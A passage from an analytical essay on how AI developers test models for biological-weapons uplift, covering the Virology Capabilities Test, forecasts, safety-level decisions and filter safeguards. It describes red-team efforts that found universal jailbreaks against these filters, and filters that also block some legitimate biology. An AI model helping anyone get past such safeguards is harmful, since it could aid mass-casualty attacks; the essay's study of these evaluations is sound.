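The lead-time rule assumes that progress continues at roughly its recent rate. If a score jumps by 30 points between one model and the next, a 24-point margin gives no warning. Tests during training help, but Anthropic acknowledged that a partly trained model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning will bring out, and that performance may not rise steadily during a training run.

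Some apparent jumps come from how a test counts success. Suppose a task has ten steps, and successive models get each step right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. A forecaster who saw only the first two results and drew a straight line through them would predict about 7% for the fourth model. Scoring each step separately would show steady progress. Dragan and colleagues mention research at Google DeepMind on a related problem, estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

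A better prompt or a new tool can also make a trained model suddenly more capable, without a new training run to trigger a retest. The three-month rules are meant to catch such gains. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, which concerns computer security, its staff find a much more effective way to prompt a model, and their new forecast shows the next model reaching the "critical" level within six months. OpenAI would then halt the next model's training until adequate safeguards were in place.

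Anthropic tried to allow for this in the threshold. A model counts as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost would make it dangerous. This is a strong precaution against known techniques. It also means that training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could cheaply remove the refusals. But testers can only try the methods they know about, and a better one may appear a year later. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were an emergency.

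A test can also become too easy before models reach the threshold. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out that most tests were much easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot guide a novice through a weapons project, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is hard to interpret, because a model can answer the questions and still be far from able to guide anyone.

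The lead-time rule can then give the wrong answer. Suppose successive models score 60, 85, 94 and 95 on a test where mistakes in the answer key make 95 the highest possible score. The test can no longer measure progress, but a company that looked only at the last two results would conclude that progress had almost stopped and that it needed hardly any margin.

Karnofsky's solution was the *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For biology, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeded, Karnofsky thought its developer should assume a strong possibility that it was dangerous, because no harder test would be practical. Designers could also use the limit eval to choose tests that were easier to run and that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval.

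The drawback is how long these tests take. If a limit eval takes nine months while effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the newest models will have nearly eight times the effective compute of the tested model when the results arrive, which is more than Anthropic's entire margin. The hardest tests give the best evidence about the model tested, but quicker tests and forecasts have to cover the models that come out in the meantime.

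### Europe's request for forecasts

All three companies planned to make forecasts, but these were mostly internal. Before training a model, Anthropic would predict the model's abilities and its chance of reaching the next safety level, but it called these predictions "not hard commitments". Google DeepMind's list of future work included forecasting when models would reach its thresholds.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability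 distribution, and developers have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies.

Developers carry out a full assessment before they release a model and, with some exceptions, have to update the assessments of their most capable models at least every six months. Throughout a model's life, they also run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves, based, for example, on time, training compute or how many people have access. They have to leave a safety margin for improvements made after a test and for any ability the testers did not draw out. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures before it goes ahead. This is a looser version of the lead-time rule because it doesn't specify how soon.

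The developer gives the full document containing these estimates to the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which can then compare them with what happens. A company could still give a range so wide, such as "2026 to 2035", that its forecast would be almost impossible to get wrong, so a probability for each year would be more useful. Under the code, developers should also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set their margins. A company that expected to reach a tier in two years but reached it in one should therefore leave a larger margin before the next.

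## Models overtake virologists on written tests, sooner than forecasters expected

The 2024 trials found little sign that GPT-4-level models helped people plan attacks, and the companies had promised to keep testing in case that changed. A much more worrying result came in April 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on a written exam about problems in virology laboratories. Months earlier, most of a panel of experts and forecasters had expected that AI would not match the best virologists on that exam until after 2030.

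### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

The nonprofit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge of virology. Most of its 322 questions are about working out why an experiment has failed, and many include pictures. The questions cover methods that have legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material.

Most earlier biology tests drew on textbooks and published methods. The VCT's writers wanted questions whose answers were not on the internet, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Many of the questions rely on tacit knowledge. An exam can cover only tacit knowledge that someone can write down, so it doesn't test manual skill. But it can test the ability to diagnose a failed experiment, which is a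 large part of laboratory work and which people often learn from colleagues rather than books.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. This strict marking also widens the gaps between scores. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get a six-statement question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). At 87% per statement, they would get it right about 43% of the time, so a modest improvement in judgement can nearly double the score. The marking is still reasonable, because one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

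SecureBio also gave parts of the test to virologists, about three dozen according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They answered questions in their own specialities that they had not seen before. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and their colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science. On the questions that matched each expert's speciality, o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

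The time limit and the ban on asking colleagues probably held the virologists back. Normally, a virologist can spend days on a failed experiment, ask colleagues about it and run it again. So the result is that o3 was better than nearly all of them at diagnosing problems quickly, alone and in writing.

Such low expert scores might also mean the answer key is flawed. Ho and Berg note that some questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. But if the key mostly reflected its writers' opinions, models could not have done so well on questions whose answers were not supposed to be online.

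Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that an older model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had already matched the median virologist on the test. GPT-4o belongs to the generation of models that gave people little measurable help in the planning trials. Either those trials were too small to detect the help, or a model can match a typical virologist on this test without being much use to someone planning an attack, or both.

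### Scores since o3

| | Date | Score on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one other model do that, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored them all. OpenAI had switched off its filters for biological questions when both GPT models were assessed, so the scores reflect what the models know rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

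Small differences between recent models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The rise of about 14 points since o3 is too large to be explained by changes of this kind.

The test has also lost much of its value as an early warning. Anthropic calls a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, and its recent models score more than twice that. A developer that wants another warning from the VCT needs a higher threshold, but there is no obvious human score to use, because some models already outscore every expert tested.

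Open-weight models have also outscored the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 13 models on a revised version of the VCT from July 2026, using only the 107 questions that need no pictures. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. The report also includes results from a SecureBio test on human pathogens that biosecurity specialists consider likely candidates for weapons. Every model scored at least 48% on that test, while the median expert scored below 31%.

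### A forecast that models had already overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had tried to work out how worrying such scores were. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

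The institute asked experts for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026. The median estimate was 0.3% without any such assumption, and 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT. If the risk were the same every year, that would be an increase from one such epidemic about every 330 years to one about every 67 years.

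Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested five teams of virologists and found that o3 had matched the best of them by April 2025. Matching a team is a stronger result than beating individuals, since teammates can catch each other's mistakes. The institute thought it likely that AI had also met a second of its conditions, which was to give good answers to long questions about biological threats.

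When the experts put the yearly risk at 1.5%, they were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected. Such a world might be more dangerous for many reasons besides a test score, so the test result alone doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%. When models overtook virologists early, the experts could either accept the higher risk or decide that the exam had been easier for AI than it looked. Strictly speaking, the second choice means admitting that the 1.5% was a mistake, because the question had already assumed an early date.

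A later survey from the same institute suggests that forecasters did not simply move to the higher figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 77 people that the institute questioned after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the top team. Their median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the later definition was slightly broader, including outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and the panel had a different make-up. Still, if experts had really believed that this exam result raised the risk fivefold, the later median would probably have been higher.

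The later panel's members also disagreed widely about the risk. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. After learning that AI had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial, the panel lowered its median only to 0.2%. Forecasters had expected high exam scores to come later than they did, but they had overestimated how much the models would help novices in the laboratory. Forecasters who respond by assuming that everything will arrive early risk overestimating laboratory help again.

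The increase in the first survey is at least similar to the sevenfold rise Righetti calculated. But Righetti assumed that AI made many more graduates capable of producing a dangerous virus, which is a much bigger step than a good exam result.

The first survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if governments also required checks on customers and orders for synthetic DNA, and developers kept the leading models closed and made them resistant to misuse. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Open-weight models that outscore virologists make this combination harder to achieve.

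### Dates for novices and experts

Another public forecast, from the second half of 2025, was much bolder about timing. Its author gave median dates for several kinds of help with biological weapons, treating basic help for experts as something that models could already provide:

- late 2025 for helping novices make known threats
- late 2026 for helping experts develop new ones
- early 2028 for helping novices develop new ones

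The first date looks about right as a date for serious suspicion. Several companies strengthened their safeguards during 2025 because they could no longer rule out this kind of help. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 may have crossed the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. But that is a weaker claim than the forecast made, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant uplift for novices. There is no public proof that models had reached the forecast level by the first date.

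The author based the second date on progress in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a programming task takes a person and how often AI can complete it. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes, and this length had been doubling roughly every four months. Two more doublings would take it past eight hours by about April 2026. At an 80% success rate, models can usually handle only tasks about a quarter as long, so reliable eight-hour work would take another two doublings, until December 2026. The author thought a model that could do a full day's expert work would probably be able to help experts with new biological threats.

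Biology research requires more than the ability to work for a long time. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had not reached its second threshold, which concerns expert work on new threats. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to offer optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It also missed how errors build up over a long project. One company's judgement of one model is evidence against the forecast for late 2026, but it can't prove the forecast wrong. It also suggests that the length of the programming tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to its scientific judgement. The forecast of early 2028 for novices developing new threats is still open.

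### From a high score to a weapon

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined whether eight AI companies' biological tests measured the danger that an amateur could make a weapon. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT, parts of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, and the WMDP benchmark were especially common.

Ho and Berg thought the VCT was by far the best of the three. WMDP often reads like a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, models look for errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory methods, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Models had also nearly reached the highest possible scores on most public biology tests, often within two years, so a developer could learn little from testing another model on them.

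Anthropic had described the VCT as saturated too, because its model had passed the experts' average. Ho and Berg objected that a test is saturated only when models score near its maximum, and o3's 43.8% was far below that. The 2026 scores support them, since models have kept improving. It is useful to know when models pass the experts, but a company that treats this as saturation could retire a test that still distinguishes better models from worse ones.

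The companies disclosed little about most of their other tests. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial in which people used its model Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a weapon. The company treated a fivefold improvement in scores as a sign of significant added risk. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not explain the scale. Keeping the tasks secret is reasonable, but publishing the range of possible scores would hardly help an attacker. Anthropic still published more than its competitors. Ho and Berg found no published biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

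The tests left out almost all physical obstacles. A written test can't measure how well someone handles cells, or whether they can get into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstated both obstacles, because many people already have access to laboratories and experts do not seem to rank manual skill far above other difficulties. They accepted that only physical trials could address the objection, but said even these might mislead. Organisers who supply the equipment remove a real obstacle, and a trial lasting a few weeks can't show what someone might achieve by persisting for years.

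They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out, and they largely supported Anthropic's decision to add safeguards. These positions are consistent because, as Karnofsky had explained, high scores remove a reason to be confident that a model is safe without proving that it is dangerous.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. With AI, they scored about 28% on the VCT, compared with 22% for experts, although the experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices generally had plenty of time. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the best models scored much higher on their own, so much of the models' knowledge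 did not make it into the novices' answers, even on written tests that required no lab work.

### How much practical skill matters

Ho and Berg thought the tests left out too much to prove danger. Brent and McKelvey, who do not accept tacit knowledge as a barrier, think safety assessments underestimate the danger. Their main historical example is the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no scientific training, learned from online sources, and solved unexpected problems as they arose. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic summary, reports their view that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory procedures for working with animal viruses.

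They used this and other cases to list the elements of success that a model can put into words, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. They then questioned three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) about producing a known virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated people towards biological weapons.

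The first version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, from June 2025, called for better tests but warned that it might already be too late for them to make a difference. The final version, from December, dropped that warning from its summary and said that measures beyond testing may be needed.

The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can do difficult technical work, but it is hard to use as evidence about AI. The Norwegian succeeded with the internet alone, which suggests that the baseline is already dangerous but doesn't show how much a chatbot adds. The case is also a single success, chosen because it succeeded, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with far greater resources. Estimating how often determined amateurs overcome practical obstacles would require counting those who gave up or made something that didn't work, and most of them leave no record.

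The conversations with the models show that models can describe a procedure, but they do not measure uplift, because they involved no novices and no comparison group. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that an attacker would have to do much more than put genetic material into cells and wait for a virus to appear. The paper adds that working out why one experiment failed, and fixing the next, is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. Models are now very good at the written part of that skill, which the VCT tests, so this objection is weaker than it would have been in 2023. It still applies to anything a person has to notice or do at the bench.

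SecureBio and RAND analysed participants' conversations with chatbots during the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. This supports Brent and McKelvey's complaint that people blame tacit knowledge too readily, but it undermines their claim that models from a year earlier could guide users accurately. More accurate models would remove the problem of bad advice, but novices would still have to learn the manual work.

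## Safeguards switched on without proof of danger

Until the spring of 2025, the leading AI companies justified their releases by arguing that their models could not give dangerous help with biological weapons. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model without making that argument. None of them had proof that its model was dangerous, but each switched on stronger safeguards because it could not show that the model was safe without them.

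### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one level above the protections that had covered all its earlier models. By then, a model met the ASL-3 threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

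Anthropic had started preparing one model earlier. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to need only the ordinary protections but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them and expected to need practice running them.

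Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It had concluded only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. Under its rules, a model needed a higher level of protection if it reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not established that it was sufficiently far below. Anthropic would keep testing Opus 4, and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

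### The planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte scored the plans against a list of key steps. The average score was 25% with internet resources alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time as Opus 4), and 63% with Claude Opus 4, though every participant made critical mistakes.

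| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with the internet group | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| First long virology task (0 to 1) | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task (0 to 1) | The same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

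The Opus 4 group's plans scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group's, below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for acceptable uplift. The company still judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3. The uncertainty in the figures supports this judgment. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of ±13 points but did not explain what the margin meant. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. If it is the standard deviation of people's scores, the range is about 1.7 to 3.8. Both ranges extend above 2.8, so the trial could not show that the uplift was acceptable.

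Under either interpretation, the 38-point gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. The 2024 planning trials had found no difference this clear. But Anthropic did not report whether it assigned people to groups at random, or whether the markers knew who had used Claude. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker test than a real attempt.

Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which may explain the fivefold figure that had puzzled Ho and Berg. A rise in score from 20% to 100% is both a gain of 0.8 and a fivefold increase. Anthropic may therefore have expected the internet group to score about 20%, in which case only perfect plans would have reached the threshold.

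The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task and between the two thresholds on the other. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than two older Claude models, though Anthropic considered the marking of that test unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Deloitte also wrote the weapons questions and marked the planning trial, which meant that much of the evidence depended on one consultancy's view of what makes a plan dangerous.

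Sonnet 4 shows how much judgement the decision involved. It scored between the thresholds on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's method called for more evaluation, yet the company concluded that the model did not need ASL-3. Deloitte had found it similar to the previous model, and its result in the planning trial was lower, although that trial used an earlier and probably weaker version. The conclusion is defensible, but it does not follow from the scores alone.

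### OpenAI's forecast and its first "High" models

OpenAI announced its change of approach before it had a model that required it. On 18 June, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability. It now defined this as meaningful help that enables novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3, which it still rated below High, and had used the experience to improve the safeguards.

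People worried about future models had been asking for this kind of preparation. But the forecast was hard to prove wrong, because OpenAI gave no date or probability and decided for itself which models counted as High. It admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse.

A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first launch the company treated as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acted anyway because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold.

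A hypothetical example shows why that worry is sensible. Suppose the threshold is 100 points, a test can be wrong by 5 points, and successive models score 91, 94, 97 and 100. Each 3-point increase is smaller than the test's possible error. A company that asks only whether each model is clearly more dangerous than the last will approve all four, even though the fourth reaches the threshold.

The new evidence about ChatGPT agent was mixed. SecureBio's staff found it about as good as o3 on most biology tasks but better at those that required searching many sources. On ten questions chosen because they required a thorough literature search and o3 usually got them wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already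 had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The threshold concerned novices, so these findings gave OpenAI reason to suspect that the model had crossed it but fell well short of showing that it had.

In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High too, and based the decision even less on what the model itself could do. In *GPT-5*, the model's system card, the company again reported no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and described it as still on the cusp. It said it was acting "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". SecureBio had found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had released in April as below High. The different classifications make sense if the label is a decision about when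 to have safeguards running rather than a measurement of the model.

### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind's decision followed its published rules most closely. The company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reports that the model had reached the early-warning threshold for the company's first level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the level itself if it can significantly assist someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind wrote that it needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had reached that level.

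The warning came mainly from expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external specialists worked through scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but thought the model helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Outside testers noticed that the model occasionally made mistakes only an expert would catch. The estimates are informed opinions, since nobody measured how novices performed with and without the model. They reasonably support an early warning, but deciding whether the model is actually dangerous requires stronger evidence.

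All of these releases came near the start of the window Amodei had given in 2023, which ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic's came about two months before the window began. But no company claimed that its model could fill in all the missing pieces.

### When the safeguards have to carry the argument

Soon after GPT-5 came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, described a change in how the companies argued that their models were safe. They had earlier claimed that their models lacked dangerous abilities, which he thought their test results did not support. Now Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, so they had to argue that the models were safe even if they did.

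A low test score can support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Once the score is too high to be reassuring, only safeguards can keep the risk down, so the burden of proof moves to them. Suppose a company wants at most a 2% chance that its model gives dangerous help to a determined attacker. If its tests show at most a 2% chance that the model is capable of this, it needs no special safeguards. If the chance is 50%, the safeguards must fail no more than 4% of the time (0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02). OpenAI seemed to recognise that this is a demanding standard. In an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), a company representative put the requirement at "near perfection".

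Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful biological information. The company reasoned that making a weapon takes repeated help over a long time, so it concentrated on stopping *universal jailbreaks* rather than blocking every fact. These are techniques that get round a model's protections reliably enough to extract a long series of answers. OpenAI used a similar system, with one model to identify conversations about biology and another to decide which answers were safe to show. Both companies also look for misuse that the filters miss. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months, which would give it time to notice and ban the account.

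The companies asked outsiders to attack these defences. Over four rounds of testing, the British government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. For GPT-5, 19 people with doctorates in biological fields spent about 380 hours looking for weaknesses and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of the 46 contained specific information of practical use, and that its monitor would have blocked them. The number of flaws found does not show how many remain. OpenAI accepted that people might discover more after release and called the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized", but gave no figure.

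OpenAI also tested ChatGPT agent on contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on biological threats, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other 36.9% with and 37.8% without. OpenAI tested whether the benefit was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, a threshold it had chosen in advance, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing whether the benefit was smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect, strong on one quiz and borderline on the other.

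But these people used the agent with an early version of its safeguards, and no group used it without them. The result is somewhat reassuring about the product, but it is weak evidence of whether the model had crossed the threshold, because the model may have been unable to help or the safeguards may have stopped it. An hour is also a short test of safeguards against someone willing to keep trying for months.

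### Weaker claims about theft

Filters work only while the company runs the model. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the filters. In the example above, if there were a 10% chance that an attacker could get a stolen copy, the overall risk would be at least 5% (0.5 × 0.10), however good the filters were.

Stein-Perlman found the companies' claims about security weaker than their claims about filters. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against most attackers, including organised criminals. But shortly before its standard took effect, Anthropic had changed it to exclude insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thought this exclusion probably applied to many employees, and outside hackers can often get in by compromising an employee's account.

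OpenAI disclosed much less. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it gave the same short list of measures, such as access control and monitoring, and did not say which kinds of attacker it could stop. Google DeepMind claimed to meet the second of RAND's five security levels. Stein-Perlman believed this claim but thought the models of 2025 needed the third level, because criminals who stole one might publish it. xAI claimed to be secure against determined attackers other than governments, a claim Stein-Perlman considered very implausible.

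Stein-Perlman rated the filters more highly, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that the filters worked, though not a complete argument that their models were safe. Google DeepMind had an internal council review such an argument before launch but published almost none of it. Stein-Perlman thought nearly all the danger would come from more powerful future models, and judged the companies' current work mainly as a sign of whether they would be ready for them. By that standard, the security claims are more worrying, since a more powerful model is also more valuable to steal.

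### What precaution leaves unanswered

One objection to acting early is that nobody finds out whether the model crossed the threshold. In September, more than three months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the decision as precautionary. Anthropic mentioned a "healthy debate" among its staff about how large the risk was and whether they could estimate it meaningfully. Once a company has put safeguards in place, it has less reason to run a difficult trial that might show it didn't need them. Forecasters also lose a chance to check their predictions, because "we could not rule it out" could be true of either a dangerous model or a harmless one.

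The safeguards have drawbacks for other people too. OpenAI set its filters to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, knowing that they would sometimes block legitimate biology. Both companies planned to give vetted researchers fuller access, which should reduce the problem but won't help a student or a small laboratory without the right credentials. If the models turned out to be harmless, these people would have lost some access for no benefit. Still, a company can loosen or remove a filter at any time.

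Another objection is that the companies choose their own evidence. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, notes that the framework that set the rules for Opus 4 was voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July table covering seven AI companies, lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The table may cover only recent models, since OpenAI and Meta had both run trials in 2024. Even so, outsiders had no common test for comparing the companies' decisions. OpenAI placed o4-mini below its High threshold, while Anthropic gave Opus 4 its strongest protections yet. Ho and Berg considered the two models broadly equal in capability, but nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

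In 2025, companies accepted extra work without proof that it was necessary, so the usual suspicion that they go easy on their own products applies less to those decisions. The more relevant problem is that outsiders could not check a company's decision, whichever way it went. If Anthropic had instead decided that 2.53 was comfortably below 2.8, few people outside the company could have argued with it, because the marking scheme was secret.

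OpenAI's main reply to demands for proof was that it is not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards. Its staff made the same argument when ChatGPT agent came out. One of them admitted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) that the company could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, praises the decision to apply safeguards as an example for other developers.

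OpenAI is right that an attack would be a terrible way to learn that a model was dangerous. That justifies acting before the evidence is in, but it does not excuse a company from collecting the evidence. Most sceptics were asking for better experiments, and a company can run those while its filters are on.

Both companies planned to collect more evidence. OpenAI was investing in laboratory studies of novices. Anthropic had run a small pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to make a difference. The company suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. A pilot with eight people doing basic tasks is weak evidence for that, and Anthropic agreed that it needed a larger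 study. By September 2025, it was helping to pay for one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

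## Trials with novices, and what changed before the results were read

The Frontier Model Forum and two other funders paid for the largest laboratory trial of novices so far. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, let 153 people use a laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them access to AI. It counted how many could do work resembling the steps for making a virus, and AI made no significant difference to that number. By the time Active Site published this result in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones its participants had used.

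### Eight weeks in a laboratory

No participant had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other fields.

The organisers gave everyone four hours' training in using chatbots, then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines for the internet group, and blocked email and messaging for everyone so that nobody could ask an expert.

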